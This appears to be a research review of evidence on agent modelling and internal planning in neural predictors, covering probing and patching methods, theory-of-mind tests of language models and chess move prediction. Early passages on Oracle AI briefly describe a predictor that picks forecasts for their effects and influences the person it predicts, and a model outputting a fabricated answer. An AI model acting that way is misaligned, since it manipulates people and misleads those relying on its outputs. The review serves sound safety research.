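# Evidence of agent modelling and internal planning in neural predictors

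## What counts as modelling an agent or planning, and how it is tested

A neural predictor is a network trained to predict what comes next, such as the next word of a text or a chess player's next move. Language models such as GPT-4 and Claude start out as predictors of text. People wrote most of the text these models learn from, and their beliefs, aims and characters shaped what they wrote. Researchers have therefore looked inside predictors for agent models, internal representations of someone's beliefs, goals or traits that the network uses to predict that person's words or choices. They have also looked for signs of planning, where a network works out a later part of its own output before producing it. Both searches bear on the more general question of whether a network must run something like an agent inside itself to predict that agent accurately.

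The answer matters for Oracle AI proposals, which aim to build systems that only answer questions and never act. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose one such system in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They hold that a predictor can contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself, provided that training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. If predicting an agent meant running it, that separation would be much harder to keep. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives an example of what could go wrong. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the true chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of 90% triggers the extra care, which lowers the chance to 20% and makes the forecast badly wrong. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%,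 which leaves the patient without extra care. Ordinary training by small corrections would not settle on that forecast, but a network that had learned to search for the best-scoring prediction could.

### Four things that predicting an agent can involve

Suppose a network has to predict how Ana, playing Black, will respond when White leaves a pawn as bait for her queen. If she takes the pawn, White can trap the queen a few moves later.

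The network might rely on surface regularities. In its training games, players in similar positions took the pawn eight times out of ten, so it predicts that Ana will take it, without using any information about her in particular.

The network might hold an agent model. In that case, it has used Ana's earlier moves to represent her as a careful player who distrusts free pawns, and this representation causes it to predict that she will decline the pawn. Replacing it with the representation of a greedy beginner would change the prediction.

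The network might simulate Ana's deliberation, which means carrying out steps that correspond to hers. For example, it might work out that if her queen takes the pawn, White's knight comes out and the queen has no square left, so it drops that idea, as Ana would, and considers a bishop move. It stops at the depth where she would stop and outputs the move she would settle on. An agent model can supply the starting point for this simulation, but the network can also use one to predict her move without simulating any deliberation, for instance from the generalization that careful players decline the pawn.

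The network might also have goals of its own and choose its forecast for its effects. Suppose Ana can see the forecast on a screen. If the network outputs "she takes the pawn" because Ana will then follow the suggestion and make the forecast come true, it is influencing Ana's move as well as predicting it. A network could simulate Ana in full without having any goal for what she does.

A network can predict goal-seeking agents accurately and still perform badly when used as an agent. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a three-round card game. Opening with a heart earns ½ on average, whatever follows. Opening with a diamond can secure a reward of 1, but only if the later choices are right, and most players in the training data get them wrong. When asked for the moves of a successful player, the predictor opens with a heart because players who did so fared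 better on average. This choice correctly reflects the players in its data but doesn't take into account the predictor's own later play, which would have been free of errors after a diamond.

Philosophers have a similar dispute about how people predict each other. *Rethinking the Simulation Theory* (Gordon, 2025) contrasts the view that people rely on implicit knowledge about minds with the view that they use mental simulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* illustrates simulation with chess: a player mentally switches roles with her opponent, uses her own decision-making to choose a move based on the opponent's beliefs and goals, and attributes that move to the opponent. People already have a decision-making mechanism to use for simulation, but a neural predictor has one only if training produced it.

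The word "simulator" also has a looser use. The pseudonymous writer janus, as quoted in a comment under the essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, applies it to any model trained to predict its data, since one can sample from such a model repeatedly to extend a text. This definition covers every language model and doesn't settle whether any of them goes through an agent's deliberation. *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* adds that a model's output reflects a distribution over the hidden causes that could have produced the text so far, so even a very capable model need not be running one particular simulation.

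### Whether accuracy forces simulation

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that it does, but only near the top of the scale. His subject is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory in which a predictor examines a person and guesses which of two options that person will choose. He imagines a town where the predictor sorts people into categories by the church they belong to, the library books they have borrowed or their bowling scores, and gets 80% of the choices right. For an accuracy like 99.99% he thinks the predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts in detail, along with the room, because a choice can turn on whether an old memory surfaces or a pencil lead breaks. (If the chooser were a program on a digital computer, the predictor could simply copy it and run the copy on a faster machine.)

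This standard is well above what language models achieve on human text, where many continuations are usually possible. So predicting people fairly well does not show that a model simulates them. The amount of computation a model uses does not show this either. A theorem in complexity theory suggests that predicting an agent might take as much computing power as the agent uses to choose, but Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, points out that this cannot stop one agent from predicting a different one. And a predictor that uses as much computation as its subject may still carry out different steps.

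Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, goes further and doubts that a good predictor must resemble what it predicts. An actress playing an error-prone person has to guess which errors that person will make, but guessing correctly does not make her error-prone. Someone who predicts how a flint handaxe will chip does not do so by behaving like a handaxe. He concludes that the GPT models are predictors and not simulators. One reader objected that this conclusion goes beyond the argument, because the training task is prediction but that does not determine what kind of computation the trained network performs. Paul Christiano (2023), in a comment on the essay, agreed with Yudkowsky in expecting such models to think very differently from humans. He added that the training objective alone leaves open whether a model does its most useful thinking "in order to" predict a human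 or "via" predicting one. If Christiano is right, finding out requires examining particular networks.

### How a language model computes its prediction

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines it as a conditional distribution $p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1})$, which assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far. Training adjusts the network's weights on passages from a large collection of text so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities. The training signal contains no direct information about what the writer believed or wanted. To produce text, the model outputs one token, which is added to the input, and the process repeats.

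Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector of numbers for each position in the sequence, that is, for each token, and updates these vectors in a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module brings in information from other positions (in a language model, only from earlier ones). A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their result to what is already there:

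$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the set of vectors after layer $\ell$. The running sum is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared channel, where later layers can read what an early layer writes. The vector at one layer and one position is called an activation. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the probabilities for the next token.

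A transformer carries nothing from one output token to the next except the text and the activations at earlier positions, which attention can read again. If the model plans a word in advance, those activations must contain some trace of it before it appears in the text.

### The methods and what their results can show

Behavioural tests are the easiest to run, since they need only inputs and outputs. To test for an agent model, researchers might give a language model a story in which a character believes something false, and ask what the character will do. A correct answer shows that the network can answer questions of that form, but not how it does so, since a regularity in the training text may be enough. A wrong answer is also hard to interpret, because the wording may have caused the error.

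A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a network's internal activations. A linear probe computes $Wh + b$ from an activation $h$ and turns the result into a guess. For example, Andreas generated 10,000 short documents, each a string of ten statements by a single author. Some authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and some believed everything in both. He then trained a small LSTM, an older type of network that carries one running state through the text, to predict these documents without labelling the authors. A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token identified the type of author in 98% of new documents.

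High probe accuracy shows that the information is present in the network, provided the probe is not computing the property itself. A flexible enough probe can find patterns even in noise. Barez and colleagues describe one safeguard, which is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and measure how much more accurate the real one is. Another is to prefer simple probes. Low accuracy is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because the network may hold the property in a form that a simple probe cannot read.

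Steering changes a network's activations instead of only reading them. Researchers add a vector to an activation, $\tilde h = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and observe the output. A common choice for $v$ is the average activation on examples with some property minus the average on examples without it. Andreas did something close to this with his toy network. He set its starting state to the average state from documents by the first type of author, and 89% of the statements it then generated were ones that such an author believes. The author's type could thus be read from the state and used to control the text. Andreas does not conclude that the network is itself an agent, since it does not express a consistent set of beliefs from one document to the next.

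A successful steering experiment shows that a direction can influence behaviour. It does not show that this direction is the only one that matters, or that the network relies on it in ordinary use, because strong steering can produce activations that never occur normally. When steering fails, the researchers may have picked the wrong layer or strength. Deleting the direction a probe has found can also be inconclusive. If performance drops, the deleted information probably mattered, or the deletion damaged something else as well. If performance does not change, the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

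In activation patching, researchers run the network on two inputs that differ in the property of interest, then copy an activation from one run (the donor) into the same place in the other. If the output shifts towards the donor's output, the activation carries information that the network uses. The patched values come from the network itself, so researchers do not have to construct a vector. A whole activation also carries information unrelated to the property, so a careful experimenter may transplant only the part that a probe has identified. If the output does not shift, the experiment shows only that patching this layer and position was not enough.

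The most detailed method breaks activations into features. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers train a transcoder, a substitute for an MLP that computes the same output from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any time. They label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely. An attribution graph then shows which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. Claims of simulation need this kind of evidence because they are about a sequence of steps, which a probe for the final move would not establish.

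Each graph typically explains a single output token and may omit other pathways that contributed to it. When a feature is missing, the model may lack it or the transcoders may have failed to capture it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found features for small numbers such as 1 more often than for larger ones in the Qwen-3 language models, and could not tell which was the case for the missing features.

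### Readable information that the network does not use

Hanna and Ameisen give a small example of how a probe can mislead. Suppose a network always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on by adding 2 to the last number. A probe trained on the network's activations after each number to predict the number three steps later will always be right. After a 4, for example, it will predict 10. But the activations only need to encode the current number, since the probe has only learned to add 6. The network doesn't compute 10 until it reaches 8 and adds 2.

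Patching can show this difference if the intermediate numbers are held fixed. Replacing the activation at 4 with the one from 36 makes the network continue 38, 40, 42. The change in the number three steps later isn't proof of a plan, because it came through the numbers in between. If the network is fed 6 and 8 regardless of what it outputs, 10 follows as before. If the network had fixed on 10 in advance, changing that plan could change the later number even with the steps between held constant. Hanna and Ameisen therefore reserve the word "planning" for representations that cause the later word and also shape the words leading up to it.

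*Representation in large language models* (2025) requires that a representation carry information and that the network be able to use it, and offers probing as a simple test of both. The test has some merit, because a linear probe uses the same sort of operation as the network's own layers, so a later layer could read whatever the probe can. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reports a stronger assumption in the field, that linear probes reveal features the network actually uses.

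Ravichander and colleagues (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a network relies on the information it encodes. They compared language networks trained on ordinary data with networks trained on control data, where a given linguistic property could not help with the task. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both. *What do your logits know?* (2026) mentions a case in which probes found the correct answer in the activations of models that output a fabricated one. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to test them.

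Hanna and Ameisen ran both kinds of test on the same task. They gave language models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. They used a probe to predict which of the four most common animals would appear, based on the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any of its answer. On Meta's Llama-3 8B, the probe's F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) was 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer except the first. An earlier study by Dong and colleagues had treated successful probing in a similar set-up as evidence of planning.

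Then they replaced those last-token activations, at every layer, with the ones from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they patched, the other prompt's animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and the original animal stayed in more than 70%. So the activations from which the probe had decoded the animal mostly did not determine which animal appeared. The models may still have chosen one at another position, since the patch covered only one position and they could still attend to the rest of the prompt.

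## Theory-of-mind tests of language models

Researchers can only probe or patch a network whose activations they can read. For most commercial language models they have only the model's output text, and many have borrowed their tests from developmental psychology. Psychologists call the ability to track other people's mental states "theory of mind", and they often test it with a false-belief task, which asks questions about a character who is mistaken. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the task in 1983 to find out when children understand that other people can be wrong. Children usually begin to pass it at about four.

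### How the false-belief task works

In one common version, unexpected transfer, somebody moves an object while its owner is away, and the question is where the owner will look for it. In the other, unexpected contents, a container's label doesn't match what is inside. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, reprints an unexpected-contents item from a study by the psychologist Michal Kosinski. A bag full of popcorn, with no chocolate in it, is labelled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, which she has never seen before. She cannot see inside it, but she reads the label.

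Kosinski had GPT-3.5 complete three sentences about Sam. The first is a control that checks whether the model has kept track of the facts of the story. Sam opens the bag and "can clearly see that it is full of" something, and the correct word is "popcorn". The second tests directly whether the model can predict her belief ("She believes that the bag is full of"), and the correct word is "chocolate". The third tests this indirectly. Sam is delighted to have found the bag, and the text continues "She loves eating". The model has to infer from her delight what she thinks the bag contains, so the correct word is again "chocolate". GPT-3.5 gave the correct words probabilities of 100%, 99% and 82%.

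The answers are informative only in combination. A model that always answers "popcorn" is giving the bag's contents regardless of what Sam believes, and one that always answers "chocolate" is repeating the label. A model that represents Sam's belief separately from the facts should answer "popcorn" to the control question and "chocolate" to the other two. But a model would give the same answers if it followed a cruder rule of naming the bag's contents when somebody looks inside and repeating the label otherwise. Distinguishing the two requires a story that changes what Sam believes but not the label.

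### The dispute over GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Kosinski concluded in his first report, in February 2023, that the best models did about as well as nine-year-olds. He later took more care to rule out memorized answers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reports that an assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks for the version published in 2024, and that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) gives GPT-4's score as 75%. Kosinski argued that sceptics must accept either that the psychologists' tests are valid, and so language models have a theory of mind, or that the tests need serious re-examination. He accepted the first option.

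Ullman replied in the same month. He kept Kosinski's stories but changed details that should alter the character's belief. In one version, the bag is made of transparent plastic, so Sam can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that she believed it held chocolate. For the sentence about what she loves eating, it now gave popcorn 58% and chocolate 36%, but an accidental extra space in the story was enough to make chocolate the more likely answer again. It gave "chocolate" 98% when Sam could not read, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the false label herself. In a transfer story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark believed the cat was in the basket, although he had moved it himself.

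Ullman tried only a handful of stories on one model, but he argued that such failures should outweigh a good average. If a machine gets 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorized a table instead of learning to multiply. He also rejected Kosinski's dilemma, arguing that one can trust the test with people and distrust it with machines, because when we judge another mind we can consider how it is likely to reach its answers.

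Natalie Shapira and colleagues then applied Ullman's changes systematically. Their study's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from its questioners. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024), which reused some of their stories, reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each got 18.8% of the transparent-container items right, whereas guessing between the two words would have given 50%. GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 here, although it did much better on many other tests.

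The largest early comparison with people, by contrast, found that models and people all scored at or near the maximum on false-belief tests, both on published items and on new ones written with the same logic. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave five kinds of test to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B, with 15 separate runs per model and test, and recruited 1,907 people in all.

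Their faux pas test shows that a score can understate or overstate a model's ability. In one story, Lisa tells her friend Jill that the curtains in Jill's new house are horrible, and the key question is whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new. GPT-4 did worse than people on such questions, but nearly all of the two GPT models' errors were replies that the story did not give enough information. When the researchers asked instead which answer was more likely, GPT-4 was right every time. LLaMA2-70B did better than people on the original question, but the correct answer was "no" in every story, and follow-up tests suggested that the model was simply inclined to say that the speaker did not know.

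### What the altered stories test

The simplest explanation for the early passes is contamination, meaning that the test items or close copies of them were in the training text. Keller and Eisenmann report this objection to the results of Strachan and colleagues. They also mention a test set that Zhuang Chen and colleagues wrote from scratch, on which GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people. Memorized wording can't explain why models passed the new false-belief items that Strachan and colleagues wrote, but a more general shortcut could. The new items share a plot with the old ones, and a model that has learned the plot (object moves, owner returns, owner looks in the old place) can pass without keeping any record of what the owner saw. The altered stories are important evidence because they keep the plot but change what the character knows.

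One reply is that these stories test more than reasoning about beliefs. When Strachan and colleagues gave Ullman's variants to 757 people, the people failed on half of them too. Some of the changes involve physical facts such as transparency, and a reader who overlooks those will answer wrongly even if they reason well about beliefs.

Pi and colleagues tested this reply on 14 transparent-container stories, which they gave to each model 20 times. GPT-4 scored 20% on the original wording. Changing "transparent" to "see-through" or adding that anyone could see inside made no difference. Its score rose to 40% when the researchers added that the character looked at the container after reading the label, and to 90% when they added that she looked and "recognizes what is inside". The longer text and the mention of a mental state probably don't explain the rise, because in two control versions GPT-4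 scored 27% when the character recognized what the label said and 56% when she visualized the contents. GPT-3.5 scored only 54% with the most helpful wording.

GPT-4 could therefore give an answer that followed a character's knowledge instead of a label, so it was not only repeating the label. But in the version that worked, the story nearly states the belief being tested, which leaves little to infer. Pi and colleagues say that a reasoner with a robust theory of mind should be able to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container recognizes what is in it.

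Newer models handle most of the alterations. de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested several reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. GPT-5 and Claude made no mistakes on ordinary false-belief stories. Ullman's stories might by then have been in the training data, so the researchers wrote a new story for each of seven of his alterations and asked two questions about each story. A response scored 1 if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and 0.5 if they came close or the model corrected itself.

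| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's probability for the wrong belief (Ullman) | GPT-5, two questions on a new story (de Haan and colleagues) | Claude with reasoning, same story |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Unexpected contents* | | | |
| The container is transparent | 95% | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| The label means nothing to the character | 98% | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| A trusted friend has revealed the contents | 97% | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
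| The character wrote the false label herself | 87% | 1, 0.5 | 1, 1 |
| *Unexpected transfer* | | | |
| The containers are transparent | 94% | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| The object lies on the containers, not in them | 97% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Someone has told the owner about the move | 97% | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| The question concerns the person who moved the object | 99% | – | – |

The remaining failures are nearly all in transfer stories where the object is in plain view. In one, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude's reasoning summary described this as a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. The researchers suggest that a reader has to picture the scene to notice that Adu would see the flower when he came back. But Claude and GPT-5 both answered correctly when an unexpected-contents story used a transparent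 container, so the familiar transfer plot was probably at least part of the problem. Each change was tested with only one story, so the evidence for either explanation is weak.

Wording and procedure also still affect the results. With its reasoning switched off, Claude said that a man who had put toys in a shoe box and written "nike shoes" on it himself would believe that it contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, Claude reversed its answer. They take this as a sign that such models can often solve a problem, but not reliably, and that written reasoning makes them more reliable without giving them a new ability.

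### How much of the human pattern text statistics explain

Most of these studies tested a few commercial models whose size and training data are secret. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) instead tested 41 models with public weights, from five families, to find out how much of human performance on false-belief stories a system could learn from text alone.

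They used 12 scenarios in which one character puts an object in a start location and another moves it to an end location. Each scenario had 16 versions, which gave 192 passages. The versions varied in whether the first character was there to see the move, which location the passage mentioned first and which it mentioned most recently. They also varied in how the last sentence brought up the character's belief, either directly ("John thinks the book is in the...") or through an action ("John looks for the book in the..."). For every passage the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two locations:

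$$\text{log odds} = \log P(\text{start}) - \log P(\text{end})$$

A positive value is correct if the character missed the move, and a negative one if he saw it.

In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds depended reliably on what the character had seen, always in the right direction. Accuracy averaged 56.4% and reached 74.5% in the best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). In an earlier study, 613 people each completed one passage, and 82.7% of them answered correctly. The models' accuracy may understate their sensitivity to the character's knowledge, because a model with a strong general preference for one location can shift its log odds in response to that knowledge and still give the same answer to both versions of a passage.

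Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points, on average, with each tenfold increase in parameters, but the best model was less than half the size of the largest ones. Neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) had a significant effect of its own. The three factors together accounted for 44% of the variation in accuracy between models.

To compare the models with people, Trott and colleagues used each model's log odds as an estimate of what the statistics of text would predict for a passage, then tested whether knowing what the character had seen still helped to predict people's answers after accounting for the log odds. It did for all 41 models. The model that best matched the human pattern, again a version of OLMo 2 13B, accounted for 26% of the variation in people's answers across passages.

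Both people and models were more likely to name the start location after "thinks" than after "looks for". This verb effect was about as large in people as in a typical model, at the 49th percentile of the models' range. A model could learn it from text in which "thinks" often introduces something doubtful or false, without keeping track of who saw what. The kind of text statistics these models had learned could therefore explain all of the verb effect in people, but only part of their sensitivity to what a character knows. The main sample only included models up to about 32 billion parameters and left out the strongest commercial ones, so these results do not set a limit on what a network can learn from prediction.

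### Beliefs about beliefs

Strong models now pass ordinary false-belief tests, so researchers have turned to tests with nested beliefs. A first-order question is about what Amy believes, a second-order question is about what Amy thinks Ben believes, and so on. But a question can mention many beliefs without requiring the reader to keep them apart. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang et al., 2026) gives an example: "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four watched the cake's last move together, and each knew that the others were watching, the answer is where the cake is.

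They propose a measure called effective order. For a chain of $k$ people, take the first person, then the first two, and so on, and for each of these shorter chains find the latest event in the story that settles the answer. Call these events $s_1, \ldots, s_k$. The effective order is the number of different events among them:

$$r = |\{s_1, \ldots, s_k\}| \le k$$

In the cake example, one event settles every link, so $r = 1$ although $k = 4$. When You and colleagues checked the 120 fourth-order questions in an existing benchmark, Hi-ToM, they found that only three had an effective order of four. For 85% of the 120, the correct answer was also the answer to a shorter question or the object's actual location.

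High scores on that benchmark are therefore hard to interpret. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports 100% on Hi-ToM for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, with a prompting method that reconstructs the characters' nested perspectives. The newer GPT-6 Sol scored 79.2% when You and colleagues tested it with their own adaptation of the method, so the details of the set-up seem to matter too.

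You et al. also wrote 1,000 questions in which every link depends on a different event. When GPT-6 Sol had to answer directly, its accuracy was 92.0% at first order, 62.0% at second and 32.5% at fourth. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 69.5% at first order to 16.0% at fourth, and the average of the four commercial models tested fell from 73.5% to 20.0%. Written reasoning raised GPT-6 Sol's fourth-order score to 42% on the half of the questions written as narratives.

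People found these questions hard too. In a small pilot with three stories, participants could not reread the stories while answering. They got 33.3% right overall and 6.7% at fourth order, but 41.7% on fourth-order control questions that could be answered with shallower reasoning. A low score on the strict questions is therefore weak evidence that models lack an ability people have.

The models' errors were systematic, and they often relied on an event that determined the answer for a shorter chain of beliefs. In another experiment, a model only had to record who witnessed each event and who knew they had witnessed it, and an ordinary program worked out the nested beliefs from that record. This method averaged 76.6% accuracy on the narrative questions, compared with 55.2% for written reasoning alone. The models can often extract who saw what from the story, so much of the difficulty seems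 to lie in combining that information.

### Answering a question about a belief and acting on it

The tests so far mostly require a model to state a belief or predict a character's next step. A network could do this correctly without using the belief to make decisions. Ackerman examined this with a text game in which players watch objects go into containers and see one another leave the room. At the end of a turn, the model's teammate may have to say what is in a container. A correct answer earns a point, and the model can give up half a point to tell the teammate the contents first. This is worthwhile if the teammate has a false belief, but it wastes half a point if the teammate is already right.

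Without written reasoning, capable recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, correctly answered 99.7% of direct questions about the content of a teammate's false belief. When they had to choose an action in stories with true and false beliefs, they were right only 64.3% of the time, where always making the same choice would score 50%. The models could apply the rules, since they scored 97.4% when a list of what each player knew and believed replaced the story.

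The two scores measure slightly different things. The direct questions were all about false beliefs, so a model could get them all right by assuming that anyone who had left the room had outdated beliefs. In the action task, the same assumption would lead it to inform teammates who needed no help, which was the most common kind of mistake. But there is also some evidence that the models that succeeded tracked what the players knew, since their scores fell with extra changes in that knowledge but not with extra events that left it unchanged. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect. Finding out whether the others represented the teammate's belief but failed to use it would require examining their activations.

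*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt et al., 2026) used a coordination game. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and must choose the same word without communicating. For example, one is a baker, the other is a sailor, and the words are "dough", "anchor", "salt" and "house". If each knows the other's profession, "salt" is a natural choice because it suits both. If only the baker knows the other's profession, the baker should choose "anchor", since the sailor has no reason to think of baking. If neither knows, the neutral word "house" is the best choice.

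Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two situations. In the second, most of the other 13 models did so in only about 20–30% of games, usually because the better-informed player did not account for what its partner didn't know. Most of these were much smaller open models. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble unless prompted to consider what its partner knew.

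*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares how well people and language models predict an opponent over many rounds. In one game, the participant plays an employee who decides whether to work or shirk, and an algorithm plays an employer who decides whether to inspect. The algorithm adapts to what the employee seems to expect. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 earned an average of 0.533 points a round, not significantly different from the 0.545 that people earned. GPT-4.1 earned only 0.371, but this rose to 0.556 when the researchers had it predict the employer's move before each choice.

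With the prompt, GPT-4.1 earned more and its predictions were better than chance, which suggests that it could model the employer. But the same prompt also raised the earnings of a DeepSeek model whose predictions were no better than chance and a Gemini model whose predictions were worse than chance, so higher earnings alone may not show that a model could predict the employer. The DeepSeek model chose to work in only 1.4% of rounds without the prompt and 39.6% with it. Much of its gain probably came from no longer making the same move nearly every time.

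The second game was rock-paper-scissors against algorithms that reasoned to different depths about their opponent. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all of them. As the algorithms became more sophisticated, people's scores fell slightly and GPT-5's rose. This is stronger evidence than a single right answer to a question about a story, because the model had to infer the opponent's strategy from its moves and adjust its own play.

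Sohail and colleagues also fitted mathematical models of decision-making to the choices in the employer game. For both people and GPT-5, the best fit was a model in which the player anticipates how its own moves will influence the opponent, though even a perfect fit to GPT-5's choices would not show that it computes them this way. For people, simulations from this model reproduced how often they worked, how often they switched and how much they earned. For GPT-5, the simulations switched moves in 42.6% of rounds, while GPT-5 itself switched in 53.1%.

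## Networks trained to predict what people and players will choose

Language models learn about people's choices indirectly, from text. Researchers have also trained networks directly on records of what an agent did in many situations, to predict what it will do next. The wording of a story can't affect these results, and accuracy is easy to measure. Chess is especially useful because chess programs can search through possible future moves. Researchers can add this kind of search to a predictor and test whether it predicts people's moves better.

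### The Machine Theory of Mind network

An early example is ToMnet, a network that Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) describe in *Machine Theory of Mind*. It observes artificial agents moving around 11 × 11 grids that contain walls and four coloured objects. Each agent prefers some objects to others, and ToMnet has to predict the agent's behaviour without being given those preferences.

ToMnet has three parts. A character network turns each of the agent's past episodes $\tau_j$ into a vector and adds the vectors up:

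$$e_{\text{char}} = \sum_j f(\tau_j)$$

A mental-state network takes this summary and the agent's actions so far in the current episode, and produces a second vector. A prediction network takes both vectors and the current grid, and outputs the agent's likely next move, the object it will probably take and the squares it will probably visit. The three parts learn together from their prediction errors. ToMnet has an agent model by design, since anything it learns from an agent's past episodes must pass through the summary.

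The summaries captured real differences between agents. In one experiment, the agents were neural networks. Some were blind, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. After training on 120 of these agents, ToMnet identified the type of each of 120 new ones from their past episodes. When the researchers limited how much information the summaries could hold, the summaries also separated the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about. One group explored by following the wall on its right, and the other followed the wall on its left.

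The false-belief test used agents that could see only the 5 × 5 squares around them. An agent saw its favourite object but had to visit another square before collecting it. When it reached that square, the objects sometimes swapped places. Agents close enough to see the swap became much less likely to head back to the object's old location, while those too far away headed back as before. ToMnet predicted the same pattern, although its input showed the whole grid, including swaps that the agent had missed. It did so even when its training data contained no swaps, so it can't simply have memorized how agents react to them.

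However, ToMnet did not learn exactly how far the agents could see. It predicted that some changes outside an agent's view would affect the agent's next move. It may have learned that distant changes matter less than nearby ones, without reconstructing what the agent saw. The study did not establish whether this was the case, or whether ToMnet simulates agents' planning. In a simpler experiment, the agents chose their routes with a planning algorithm, and ToMnet's predictions broadly matched their behaviour, but the researchers did not check whether it had learned similar planning steps.

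### Predicting human chess moves

Chess ratings, often called Elo ratings, go up when a player wins and down when a player loses. The average on the website Lichess is about 1500, and 2500 is roughly grandmaster level. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained nine networks called Maia, each on 12 million Lichess games between players in one narrow rating band. They then measured how often Maia's top prediction matched the move a person had played. They left out the openings, which players often memorize, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

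The five Maia networks with reported peak figures matched between 50.8% and 52.9% of human players' moves at the level where each did best, which was usually close to the level it had trained on. Chess engines, which are built to find the strongest move, did worse. The best version of Leela matched 46% of moves, and the best version of Stockfish matched 41%. Limiting how far Stockfish could look ahead made it weaker but did not make it play more like a weak person. The strongest versions were generally best at predicting players of almost every level, including players they would easily beat.

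These percentages should not be compared with 100%, because even a predictor that understood a player perfectly could not match every move. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), which adapts a later Maia network to individual players, points out that the same amateur won't always choose the same move in the same position.

Later networks have improved on the first Maia. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them on the same 884,049 positions from fast games.

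| Model | Year | Tree search | Moves matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (the version closest to the player's rating) | 2020 | No | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 2024 | No | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | – | No | 53.7% |
| Allie | 2024 | No | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 2024 | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 2026 | No | 57.1% |

Maia-3 is the most accurate, although it has less than a quarter of Allie's parameters and does no search. It receives both players' ratings as an input, so it doesn't have to infer their skill from their moves. It also receives the seven positions before the current one, and including these made a smaller version substantially more accurate. The earlier positions help because people's previous moves can reveal their plans and weaknesses, even though choosing a good move in principle requires only the current position and a few facts about castling and repetition.

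### Whether search improves the predictions

Adding search is the most direct way to make a chess predictor imitate a player's deliberation. A method called Monte Carlo tree search explores one line of play at a time. At each position $s$ along the line it tries the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\tau(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is how well the move has turned out so far, $\tau$ is the probability that the human-trained network gives it, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The constant $c$ sets the weight of the human-trained network. After searching a fixed number of lines, the program usually chooses the move it has tried most often.

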